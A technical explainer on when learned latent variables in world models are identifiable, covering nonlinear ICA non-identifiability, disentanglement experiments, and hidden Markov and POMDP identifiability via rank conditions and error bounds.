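# Identifiability of latent states: when a model's hidden variables match the real ones

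## Hidden states, observations and what counts as recovering them

In statistics, a model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine the values of its unknown quantities. Statisticians encountered non-identifiable models decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few unmeasured ones. The same problem now arises with neural networks. A network trained on camera images or sensor readings builds internal variables, which may correspond to the physical quantities behind the data, such as positions and speeds, or may be a scrambled version that predicts equally well. Identifiability theory is the study of which assumptions rule out the scrambled versions, and to what extent.

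A proof that a machine stays within safe limits may have to rely on a learned model of the machine. Such a proof applies to the machine itself only if the model's variables correspond to the machine's in some known way.

### A robot arm behind a camera

An arm that moves flat over a table has two joints, and their angles, z₁ at the shoulder and z₂ at the elbow, fix its pose. A network has no direct access to these angles and must work from pictures taken by a camera above the table. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) reports experiments on a simulated arm of this kind, called Reacher, and its notation suits the general case.

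The pair z = (z₁, z₂) is the latent state, the true hidden variables that generate the observations. The observation map g, which much of the literature calls the mixing function, turns a latent state into an observation, x = g(z). For the arm, g covers everything between the joints and the pixels, including the geometry, the lighting and the lens. The encoder f is the learned function that turns a picture into a representation, f(x). The recovery map h = f ∘ g describes how the learned variables depend on the true ones. Nearly all the theorems are about h, although an engineer with only pictures cannot compute it, since g and z are both unknown.

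The observation map is invertible if two different latent states never produce the same picture. Invertibility is easily lost, for example when the picture shows only the fingertip. The arm can reach most points with its elbow bent either to the left or to the right, so two poses produce the same picture. The camera angle also matters. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) films Reacher from several directions and includes, as its uninformative view, a camera level with the plane of the arm. In *Single-view robot pose and joint angle estimation via render & compare* (2021), the symmetry of a real robot's gripper led to a wrong estimate of the angle between the gripper and the rest of the arm. If the latent state includes the speeds of the joints, no single still picture can reveal it.

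Experimenters can sometimes restore invertibility, and Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, recorded each pose of a simulated six-joint arm from two viewpoints to do so. Most of the theory assumes invertibility, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. If g is invertible, the picture still contains the full state, so any remaining failure comes from an unknown change of coordinates rather than from lost information.

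### What identifiability means

In the textbook definition, a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions, so that P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ only when θ₁ = θ₂. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates a failure with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 5. Even a billion flips would let us estimate only the ratio, not μ itself.

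Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it. A lack of identifiability is therefore different from two other causes of wrong answers.

Estimation error comes from limited data, or from noisy statistics computed on small samples of it. When Klindt and colleagues scaled a test up to 4,096 hidden variables, their recovery score (1 is perfect) fell to 0.66 with training batches of 256 examples, but returned to 0.999 with batches of 1,024. Optimisation failure occurs when a better-fitting model exists but training does not reach it. In the robot-pose work, for example, the fitting procedure got stuck at a local minimum and returned the wrong state. A better search could correct that error, but not the error in the gripper's angle if the two angles really do produce the same image.

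Identifiability theory assumes infinite data and training that reaches the global optimum, so it sets aside problems of estimation and optimisation (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Real training runs can therefore fail to recover hidden states that a theorem shows to be identifiable. If a theorem shows that the states are not identifiable, more data and computing power will not help as long as its assumptions hold.

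The definition needs two additions before it fits a learned model of the arm. The first is the data regime, meaning the kind of data available: still pictures, video, video with a record of the motor commands, or recordings made while someone holds a joint in place. Two models are predictively equivalent under a stated data regime if they assign the same probabilities to all observation sequences in it. Models that assign the same probabilities to every still picture may assign different probabilities to videos. Likewise, if the training data never include an elbow bent past 90 degrees, two models can be predictively equivalent on those data and differ greatly beyond that angle.

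The other addition is some tolerance for harmless differences. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of colour, which a program can store as red, green and blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness without changing any image. Both encodings are equally valid. The working definition is therefore that a model family is identifiable up to a class of transformations if every model in the family that fits the data distribution exactly has latents that differ from the true ones only by a transformation in that class. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, express this as an implication that if two models induce the same observable distribution under the data regime, they are equivalent in the chosen sense.

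Transformations are left over because, for any invertible transformation A of the angle pairs, a rival model can use Az as its latent state and g ∘ A⁻¹ as its observation map and still produce the same pictures. Only the model family can exclude this rival, by not containing it. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) shows that, for families with invertible observation maps, a transformation is left over if and only if it carries one permitted observation map into another and one permitted latent distribution into another.

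Suppose the family allows only linear observation maps and requires the latents to follow a standard normal distribution, which forms a round cloud in the plane of angle pairs. The ambiguity then includes rotations, which leave the cloud unchanged, but not stretches, which change it. If the family instead allows any independent, non-normal latents, the ambiguity includes stretches of the individual axes but not rotations. Adding assumptions to the family shrinks the ambiguity, and most of the theory consists of finding believable assumptions that shrink it a lot.

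The definition assumes that the model family contains the truth. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that talk of "true" latents also requires those latents to be real. A robot arm's joints are real, but it is much more doubtful that a tidy mathematical family contains an exact description of the arm, including its slack cables and smudged lens.

The other caution is that two separately trained networks can agree perfectly on a representation without having found the real variables. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which is agreement between training runs up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the process that generated the data. Proving structural identifiability requires further assumptions about that process. The paper also relaxes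 each definition by a tolerance ε, so that a representation within ε of a permitted one still counts.

### Degrees of recovery

The classes below run roughly from the strongest recovery to the weakest.

| Class | Recovery map | Effect on the two joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | h(z) = z | The model's two numbers are the shoulder angle and the elbow angle, in the original order and units. |
| Permutation and scaling | h(z) = ΛPz + b, with P a reordering and Λ a rescaling of each axis | Each number is one joint angle, but the order, the units, the sign and the zero point may differ. |
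| Componentwise invertible | each hᵢ(z) = φᵢ(zⱼ) for one j, with φᵢ invertible | Each number still follows one joint, but on a warped scale, so ten degrees of elbow movement may count for more in one part of the range than in another. |
| Orthogonal | h(z) = Qz, with Q a rotation or reflection | The numbers blend the joints, for example (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, while distances between poses stay the same. |
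| Affine | h(z) = Az + b, with A invertible | The numbers are two different weighted sums of the angles, and distances between poses may stretch or shrink. |
| Blockwise | h_B(z) = φ(z_B) for a block B, with φ invertible | If the scene also contains a movable target, the arm's numbers depend on the arm alone but may mix and warp shoulder and elbow together. |
| Any invertible map | h is one-to-one | Every pose has its own code, and the code may tangle the angles in any way at all. |

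The order is rough because the classes do not all nest. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that recovery up to permutation and scaling implies componentwise recovery, which implies blockwise recovery. But componentwise and orthogonal recovery do not imply each other. Componentwise recovery is better for reading off the elbow angle because it keeps the joints separate, though it can distort distances. A planner looking for the shortest route between two poses would do better with orthogonal recovery, which preserves distances but can mix the joints. Affine recovery does not guarantee blockwise recovery either, since an affine map can blend the arm with the target.

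Papers use the terms for identifiability inconsistently. Yao and colleagues use "affine-identifiability" to mean recovery up to permutation, scaling and shift, which is far stronger than the affine class in the table. Elsewhere, "linear identifiability" usually means the affine or the orthogonal class. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) say individual latents are recovered if they match the true ones up to reordering and sign only, because their latents already have a standard scale.

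### Adding time, actions and causes

Still pictures contain no dynamics. Four standard models add them, or add causes.

A hidden Markov model has a finite set of hidden states. The next state depends only on the present one, and each state emits observations with fixed probabilities: z′ ~ T(· | z) and x ~ O(· | z), where z′ is the next state. For the arm, one could divide the range of poses into a hundred cells and let the arm drift from cell to cell. Predictive equivalence is called output equivalence in this setting. Most of the table's distinctions disappear here, because an invertible map from a finite set to itself can only rename the states. Two models are permutation equivalent if they differ only in the names of their states. The risk is no longer warping or mixing, but that a model may use fewer states than the world does by merging those that behave alike. A bisimulation is a grouping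 that makes this idea precise.

A Markov decision process adds actions, so that z′ ~ P(· | z, a), and usually a reward or cost. The arm's action a is the pair of torques that its motors apply. The controller receives z itself in the fully observed version and only x ~ O(· | z) in the partially observed version, while the transitions are the same in both. If g is invertible, each camera frame determines the arm's state, so the difficulty lies in decoding the frame, even though the problem is formally partially observed. Once the state includes speeds, the controller needs several frames. The behaviour policy, π(a | z), is the rule that chose the actions during training data collection, and it limits what can be learned from those data. If the policy always drives both motors equally, the effects of the two motors can't be separated, however much video is collected.

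A structural causal model describes how hidden variables influence one another. Each variable zᵢ is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise uᵢ, written zᵢ = mᵢ(z_pa(i), uᵢ), where pa(i) lists the direct causes of zᵢ. Suppose a spring makes the elbow (z₂) bend in response to the shoulder (z₁). Then z₁ = u₁ and z₂ = m₂(z₁, u₂), and the joint probability factors into p₁(z₁) p₂(z₂ | z₁).

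An intervention is an outside change to how one variable is generated, replacing one factor and leaving the others alone. A perfect intervention removes all influence from the variable's causes, replacing p₂(z₂ | z₁) with some q₂(z₂). Disconnecting the spring and moving the elbow at random would be a perfect intervention, and clamping the elbow at 90 degrees is the extreme case. A soft intervention only alters the influence, replacing p₂(z₂ | z₁) with a different q₂(z₂ | z₁), as a stiffer spring would.

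Actions in a decision process are often interventions, and Kori and Russo explain when they can be treated as such. The observed P(z′ | z, a) gives the effect of setting the action to a if the actions were random or, more generally, if nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the outcome once z is known. The data must also contain each action in the relevant states. Suppose a human operator slows the motors on noticing an obstacle outside the camera's view. The obstacle is then an unmeasured influence on both the action and the outcome. A model trained on those recordings can predict them perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when a computer issues the same commands.

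### How narrow a class has to be

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the elbow never bends past 120 degrees. If the model recovers the angles componentwise, this limit is a threshold on one of its coordinates, and the engineers could find the coordinate and the value by holding the arm at the limit once or twice. If the model recovers the angles only up to a rotation, the limit is a slanted line across both coordinates, and unlabelled pictures don't determine its slope. Proving that one learned coordinate stays below a threshold would then bound a mix of the shoulder and elbow angles, not the elbow angle alone. The engineers can still determine an affine map, such as a rotation, from three poses with known angles, provided the three angle pairs don't lie on one line. If the map can be any invertible function, the limit could be a curve of almost any shape, and no finite number of poses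 determines the map.

Other requirements can be met without recovering the latents exactly. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if it gives the same output for every model that fits the data equally well, even if the latents remain ambiguous. For example, the requirement "stay within 20 degrees of the rest pose", measured as a straight-line distance in the plane of angles, is unaffected by any rotation about that pose. Klindt and colleagues proved a similar result for planning, showing that if the costs do not change under rotation, the rotated model yields the same plan at the same cost as the true state. Zheng and colleagues describe a case where ambiguity does matter, in which a household robot has to slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can move the knife.

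No class is good enough for every purpose. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) notes that identifiability up to a class is useful only when the class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions. For a safety proof, we must establish which class of transformations remains once the model's predictions match the data, and whether that class is narrow enough for a proof about the model to hold for the real world.

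## Why nonlinear observations alone do not determine the hidden variables

The simplest kind of data is a large collection of unordered still pictures. Suppose that before each picture someone sets the arm's two joints at random, choosing the elbow angle without regard to the shoulder angle. The latents are then statistically independent, and independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover them by finding an encoder whose outputs are independent too. ICA calls independent latents "sources". It works when the observation map is linear, but fails when the map can be any smooth invertible function.

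### Linear mixtures

In linear ICA the observations are weighted sums of the sources, x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. Two microphones that pick up two speakers roughly fit this model, but a camera does not. The standard theorem, from Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994), is that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian (normally distributed), the distribution of x determines them up to order and scale. The scale cannot be determined because doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that Darmois and Skitovich had already proved the essential result in the 1950s.

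With two sources, each with variance 1 by convention, the matrix A has four unknown entries, but the two variances and one covariance of x give only three equations. The remaining unknown is an angle, because once we transform the data to have unit variances and no correlation, A can only be a rotation, perhaps with a reflection.

Does independence fix the angle? Suppose we turn the sources by an angle θ and the results, y₁ and y₂, are independent again. The log density of independent variables is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative ∂²/∂y₁∂y₂ must be zero. In terms of the sources' own log densities, L₁ and L₂, that derivative equals

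sin θ cos θ · (L₁″(z₁) − L₂″(z₂)).

It vanishes everywhere only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which just swaps the sources or flips their signs, or if L₁″ and L₂″ equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and the only such density is the Gaussian. So other angles work only if both sources are Gaussian, and are ruled out if just one is. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the argument for any number of sources with smooth densities.

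Two independent uniform sources fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner the second coordinate must be zero, so the coordinates now depend on each other. Two independent standard Gaussian sources form a round cloud whose density, proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, points out that the same ambiguity arises for any two Gaussian sources within a larger set. Forré also proves that linear recovery still works with added Gaussian noise, provided no source contains an independent Gaussian part.

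### The Darmois construction

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that nonlinear mixtures always have infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and they constructed families of these solutions. The oldest construction, published by Darmois in 1952, turns two observed numbers, x₁ and x₂, into independent ones, regardless of how x₁ and x₂ depend on each other.

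1. Replace x₁ with u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), its percentile rank among all the observations. Ranks are always uniform between 0 and 1, since 30% of the data have a rank below 0.3, and so on.
2. Replace x₂ with u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), its rank among only those observations that share the same x₁.

Among observations that share the same x₁, u₂ is again uniform. Its distribution is therefore the same for every x₁, so u₂ is independent of x₁. If the densities are positive, no information is lost, because u₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and u₂ together determine x₂. This construction always produces a pair of independent uniform variables, and it uses no facts about the true sources.

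Suppose the true sources are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. When x₁ is at most 1, the two steps give u₁ = x₁²/2 and u₂ = x₂/x₁. The true state (0.2, 0.6) then produces the observation (0.8, 0.6) and the learned pair (0.32, 0.75). Raising z₂ alone to 0.7 moves the learned pair to about (0.41, 0.78), so both learned coordinates change, and u₁ always depends only on the sum z₁ + z₂. Yet the learned variables are independent and uniform, like the true ones, and they reproduce the data exactly.

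The mixture in this example was linear, and linear ICA would have recovered z from the same data. The false solution appears only because we allowed nonlinear encoders, which made the model family larger.

The construction is also arbitrary, since starting from x₂ gives a different pair. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that one may first replace x₁ with some other function of both observations, which then appears to be a source. Non-Gaussian sources do not help, because a further transformation can give each uniform variable the same distribution as the true source.

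### Maps that preserve a distribution

Another kind of false solution starts from the true latents z. For some invertible maps m, m(z) has the same distribution as z. A model that uses m(z) as its latent state, and inverts m before generating observations, matches both the true latent distribution and the true observations. If z is a standard Gaussian, any rotation is such a map, but nonlinear maps that preserve the distribution can distort the latents far more.

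Let z be a standard Gaussian in the plane, and rotate each point about the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin.

| True latents | Rotation | Rival latents |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 90° | (0, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | 180° | (−1, 0) |
| (1.5, 0) | 270° | (0, −1.5) |
| (2, 0) | 360° | (2, 0) |

The distribution stays the same because the map turns each thin ring centered on the origin as a whole, and the Gaussian density is constant around each ring. Different rings turn by different amounts, but no probability moves between them. The map can be undone because each point keeps its distance from the origin, and that distance determines the angle to rotate it back.

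However, the rival's coordinates are scrambled. Only z₁ changes from row to row of the table, but the rival's first coordinate takes the values 0, −1, 0 and 2, so a value of 0 fits both z₁ = 0.5 and z₁ = 1.5. The boundary of a safety limit such as z₁ ≤ 1 is a straight line in the true coordinates but a curve that winds around the origin in the rival's.

The same problem arises when the latents are spread uniformly over a square or cube instead of being Gaussian. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a transformation that rotates the rings around an interior point by an angle that falls to zero before the rings reach the edge, so points near the edge do not move. For the arm, this means engineers could calibrate the model at every pose near the joint limits and still have the wrong coordinates in the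 middle of the range.

For other independent latents, we can stretch each coordinate until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. For two uniform latents at (0.5, 0.9), the stretching gives (0, 1.28), a 45-degree rotation gives (−0.91, 0.91), and undoing the stretching gives roughly (0.18, 0.82). The same steps leave (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so changing z₂ alone from 0.5 to 0.9 again moves both transformed coordinates.

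### Disentanglement without labels

In the late 2010s many machine-learning researchers were trying to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, in which a change in one underlying factor, such as an object's position, changes only one learned coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used the three-step recipe to prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. For two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. So even if a method that uses only images recovers the right latents, a different set of latents could have generated the same images, and the method's answer would be completely entangled with respect to that set.

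The paper called this "perhaps unsurprisingly" true, given what was known about ICA. It also allowed that real images might have some structure that existing methods happened to exploit, and its experiment tested that possibility.

They trained six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few random numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each variant changes the training objective to encourage separate factors, in most cases by pushing the numbers towards independence. They ran each method on seven image data sets with known factors. Three of these were altered versions of a standard set of simple shapes, one with random colours, one with a noisy background and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. With six settings of the regularisation strength and 50 random seeds for each combination, they trained more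 than 12,000 models, all with the same network architecture. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, computed using the true factors.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with bad settings often scored higher than runs with good ones.

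Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the runs with good disentanglement without the true factors. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with disentanglement scores. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. When only the random seed changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed too. Higher scores also did not reliably let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on what is disentangled.

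The experiment alone does not establish non-identifiability, because optimisation failure could also make the scores vary from seed to seed. But reconstruction error did not distinguish good runs from bad ones, which is what one would expect if entangled and disentangled models fit about equally well. These autoencoders also typically assume Gaussian latents, which, as Hyvärinen and colleagues observe, brings back the rotation problem in addition to the nonlinear one.

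Locatello and colleagues concluded that researchers should state their assumptions and any supervision openly. They recommended moving from unlabelled still images to weak labels, interaction and data with temporal structure, and much of the later identifiability theory addresses those settings.

### Restricting the map or adding information

The false solutions exist because the observation map is very flexible and we know only that the latents are independent. One way to exclude them is to restrict the map, but not every restriction is enough. For example, allowing only area-preserving maps would not exclude the spiral map, which preserves areas. Buchholz and colleagues proved that such rules fail in general. Requiring the map to preserve angles does work, but very few maps do so in a fixed dimension above two.

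*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) proves identifiability for a much larger class of observation maps. The map must be real analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. This includes networks with smooth activation functions but excludes functions with corners. The sources must all follow one known distribution whose density has a corner, such as the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak. If the true map and the learned one are both analytic, so is the recovery map h, and an analytic map cannot create a corner or smooth one away. So h must map the corners in the true sources' density exactly onto the corners in the learned variables' density. For two Laplace sources centred at zero, the corners lie along the two axes, so h must map the axes onto the axes. A further argument with Taylor series shows that h can only reorder the sources, flip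 their signs and shift them.

In simulations with 15 and 25 sources, the average correlation between true and learned sources was 0.92 to 0.97 for Laplace sources and 0.42 to 0.51 for Gaussian ones. If the sources are bounded, however, an analytic network can approximate the distribution-preserving maps arbitrarily closely, so false solutions fit almost perfectly. When Manring and Huang cut off the tails of the Laplace distribution, their theorem still applied, but the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.48. Joint angles are also bounded, and nothing in an arm's mechanics makes their density have a corner, so the theorem is of little use for the arm.

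Restrictions on how each latent influences the observations look more promising for cameras. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) says that methods using such restrictions need only weak assumptions about the latents and can sometimes do without independence. The paper's own condition requires each latent to affect the observations in a sufficiently distinct way, which takes many more measurements than latents. A camera with thousands of pixels provides plenty of measurements, but whether the joints affect those pixels distinctly enough depends on the particular arm and camera.

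The alternative is to leave the observation map general and add information about the latents, such as a label for each picture, the order of the frames in a video, a record of the motor commands, or recordings made under interventions.

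## Finite hidden states: when output statistics fix them up to relabelling

A hidden Markov model is the easiest setting in which to work out how much it helps to know the order of the observations. Its parameters are its starting probabilities, its transition probabilities and its emission probabilities O(x | z). A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) has a separate transition table for each action. Output-equivalent models can differ in the probabilities in their tables as well as in the names of their states, even though relabelling is the only invertible map on a finite set of states.

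### Sequence probabilities as matrix products

Let b be the column of starting probabilities. Let T be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving to state i from state j, and let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with O(x | z) in the place for each state z. The probability of observing x₁, then x₂, then x₃ is

1ᵀ D(x₃) T D(x₂) T D(x₁) b,

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones. Reading from right to left, we start with the probability of each state, multiply it by the chance that the state emits x₁, move one step forward, and repeat. The row of ones adds everything up at the end. With actions, each T becomes T_a for the action a taken at that point.

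Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, use this product to construct rival models. They choose an invertible matrix G that leaves the starting probabilities and the final sum unchanged (Gb = b and 1ᵀG = 1ᵀ) and commutes with the observation matrices (D(x)G = GD(x) for every x). The rival's transition matrix is G⁻¹TG, a similarity transformation of T. In the rival's product, each G moves past the neighbouring D(x) and cancels with the next G⁻¹. The factors left at the two ends don't change b or 1ᵀ, so both models give every sequence the same probability. With actions, the same G works for every T_a.

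The (i, j) entry of D(x)G = GD(x) is O(x | i)G_ij = G_ij O(x | j). So G can mix two states i and j (G_ij ≠ 0) only if O(x | i) = O(x | j) for every observation x.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose drivetrain is healthy, degraded or critical. Suppose a healthy or degraded drivetrain always gives a normal reading and a critical one always sets off an alarm. The drivetrain starts healthy with probability 1/4, degraded with 1/4 and critical with 1/2. A G that blends healthy and degraded in the proportions 3/4 and 1/4 turns the first model below into the second.

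| Present condition | First model: next is healthy, degraded, critical | Rival: next is healthy, degraded, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 |
| Degraded | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Critical | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.3 |

The sequence alarm, normal, alarm has probability 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15 in the first model and 0.5 × (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.15 in the rival. The two models also give every other sequence the same probability, but they differ in how often a degraded drivetrain becomes critical.

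Zhang and colleagues prove that such a rival model exists whenever two states have the same observation probabilities, all transitions have positive probability, and some longer window of observations distinguishes all mixtures of states. The rival also satisfies the last condition, so that condition does not rule it out. Because the two models generate identical data, any estimator's average error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them, even with infinitely many trajectories.

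### Three models of a fair coin

Different observation probabilities do not guarantee uniqueness either. Suppose a machine has two hidden states and picks one uniformly at random at every step. It shows heads with probability 0.2 in one state and 0.8 in the other. The overall chance of heads is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5, and the flips are independent because the state is drawn afresh each time. The same machine with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 has identical output statistics, and so does a one-state machine that flips a fair coin.

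Each machine gives every sequence of n flips a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so all three are output equivalent. But renaming the states cannot turn 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.4 and 0.6, or two states into one. Any pair of probabilities p and 1 − p would give the same output distribution, from p = 0.5, where the hidden state makes no difference, to p = 0, where each flip reveals the hidden state.

The models also give different probabilities for the hidden state after the same observation, and no number of further flips can show which is right. After heads, the first gives a probability of 0.8 that the machine was in its heads-prone state, and the second gives 0.6.

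A similarity transformation also connects the two-state machines. Its matrix G has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and multiplying the row of heads probabilities (0.2, 0.8) by G gives (0.4, 0.6). G does not commute with the observation matrices. The transformation works because the columns of T are identical, so the present state does not influence the next one. Each state of the second machine is a mixture of the first machine's states, and later outputs cannot reveal the mixing.

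### Rank conditions and the three-view argument

The coin has a singular transition matrix, so different probabilities for the present state can lead to the same probabilities for the next. The drivetrain has two states with the same observation probabilities. Excluding both problems restores uniqueness up to relabelling, and the simplest way to do this is to require the observation and transition matrices to have full rank. If the observation matrix has full column rank, different mixtures of states always give different observation probabilities.

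The proof splits a sequence into the observations before a given moment, the observation at that moment, and the observations after it. These three parts are independent given the hidden state at that moment, so they act as three separate views of that state.

Two views would not be enough. A table of past against future is a product of two matrices, F Hᵀ, where F holds the probabilities of each future given the present state and H holds the joint probabilities of each past and present state. Inserting GG⁻¹ between F and Hᵀ gives another factorisation of the same table. The third view removes this freedom, as we can see when F and H are square and invertible:

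1. For each present observation x, tabulate how often each past occurs with x and each future. This table is M(x) = F D(x) Hᵀ.
2. Add the tables over all x to get M = F Hᵀ.
3. Compute M(x)M⁻¹, which equals F D(x) F⁻¹.

The last matrix can be computed from observable frequencies alone. Its eigenvalues are the emission probabilities O(x | z), and its eigenvectors are the columns of F. Each column must sum to one, which fixes its scale, so only the order of the states remains unknown. If two states emit one x with equal probability but differ on another, a weighted sum of several M(x) separates them. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives an explicit procedure of this kind that also covers larger tables.

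Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, use a more general theorem by Kruskal. Give each view a matrix with one row per hidden state, containing the probabilities of the view's outcomes in that state. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. For r hidden states, all with positive probability, the three views determine everything up to relabelling if their Kruskal ranks satisfy

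I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

If the past and the future each have rank r, the present observation needs a Kruskal rank of only 2, meaning no two states have the same observation probabilities. The observation matrix therefore does not need full rank, and there can be more hidden states than possible observations. Once the views are known, the transition matrix can be found by solving linear equations.

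Allman and colleagues also show that, with κ possible observations, 2k + 1 consecutive observations are enough for almost all models if the binomial coefficient C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) is at least r. If we divide the robot arm's poses into 100 cells, sequences of 199 observations are enough for a sensor with two possible readings, and sequences of seven are enough for a sensor with ten. These lengths assume that the probabilities are known exactly, and estimating them takes much more data.

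The theorem requires us to know the number of hidden states. Otherwise, we could always add a state by splitting an existing one into two copies.

The fair coin also shows that one published condition for identifiability is not sufficient. Tune, Nguyen and Roughan (2013), in *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors*, proposed the condition as both necessary and sufficient. It multiplies each state's observation probabilities by its transition probabilities and requires the resulting rows to be linearly independent. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coin, the rows (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) are independent, but the coin is not identifiable. The proof shows that a certain table has a unique factorisation, but the table is indexed by hidden states, and observations do not determine it.

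### Generic and strict identifiability

A family is strictly identifiable if the output statistics of every model in it determine that model, here up to relabelling. It is generically identifiable if the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so that a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over the parameters has probability zero of being an exception. The family of all two-state hidden Markov models contains the fair coins, so it is not strictly identifiable. Petrie first showed in 1969 that hidden Markov models are generically identifiable, and Allman and colleagues give a new proof.

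For two states, let α be the probability of leaving the first state and β the probability of leaving the second. The transition matrix is singular exactly when α + β = 1, which is a line in the square of possible (α, β) values. Parameters that give both states the same observation probabilities form another thin set of exceptions.

Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is usually enough for data analysis. That is reasonable if nothing pushes the parameters towards the exceptions, but engineers set some transitions to zero and make others equal. The resulting restricted family may lie entirely inside the exceptional set of the larger one, so it needs its own proof. Allman and colleagues give a separate proof for a related model when they fix the probabilities of its hidden classes.

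Models close to the exceptions can be hard to estimate even though they are identifiable. If the machine with the 0.2 and 0.8 coin leaves each state with probability 0.495 instead of 0.5, its parameters become identifiable, but the correlation between neighbouring flips is only 0.0036. It would take about 300,000 flips for that correlation to reach twice its standard error.

### From a likelihood gap to parameter error

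Zhang and colleagues turn these qualitative conditions into an error bound. They compare a candidate POMDP with the true one by their log-likelihoods on a single trajectory of n steps. If the candidate's log-likelihood falls short of the true model's by at most Gₙ, then with high probability some relabelling of the states brings every observation and transition matrix to within

C √(Hₙ / n)

of the truth. Hₙ is Gₙ plus a term that grows with the number of free parameters and the logarithm of n. The warehouse robot, with three conditions, three actions and four possible readings, has 29 free parameters.

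The bound applies to any candidate, however it was found. Engineers cannot compute the gap directly because they don't know the true model. An exact maximum-likelihood estimate has a gap of at most zero, but training may not reach one. If a candidate loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood per step relative to the true model, its gap grows in proportion to n and the bound does not shrink.

The proof has three stages. First, a small likelihood gap implies that the candidate's predictions for the next one and two observations are close to the true ones. Second, if the data also contain enough different mixtures of hidden states, the three-view tables are well conditioned. Third, a robust version of Kruskal's theorem implies that approximately equal tables have approximately equal parameters. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013) developed such a version in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions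 with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* and applied it to hidden Markov models by splitting the sequence around a middle state.

The constant C and the required trajectory length depend on several properties of the system and the data. Two of them are smallest singular values, which measure how much a matrix can shrink the difference between two mixtures of states.

| Quantity | Meaning | Effect of a low value |
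|---|---|---|
| Observation conditioning, σ_O | Smallest singular value of the observation matrix: 0.6 for the 0.2 and 0.8 coin, 0.2 for the 0.4 and 0.6 coin | Different mixtures of states give nearly the same readings |
| Transition conditioning, σ_T | Smallest singular value over the transition matrices: zero for both coins | The next step reveals little about the present state |
| Action coverage | Lowest probability with which the behaviour policy takes any action after any observation | The data contain few examples of some actions |
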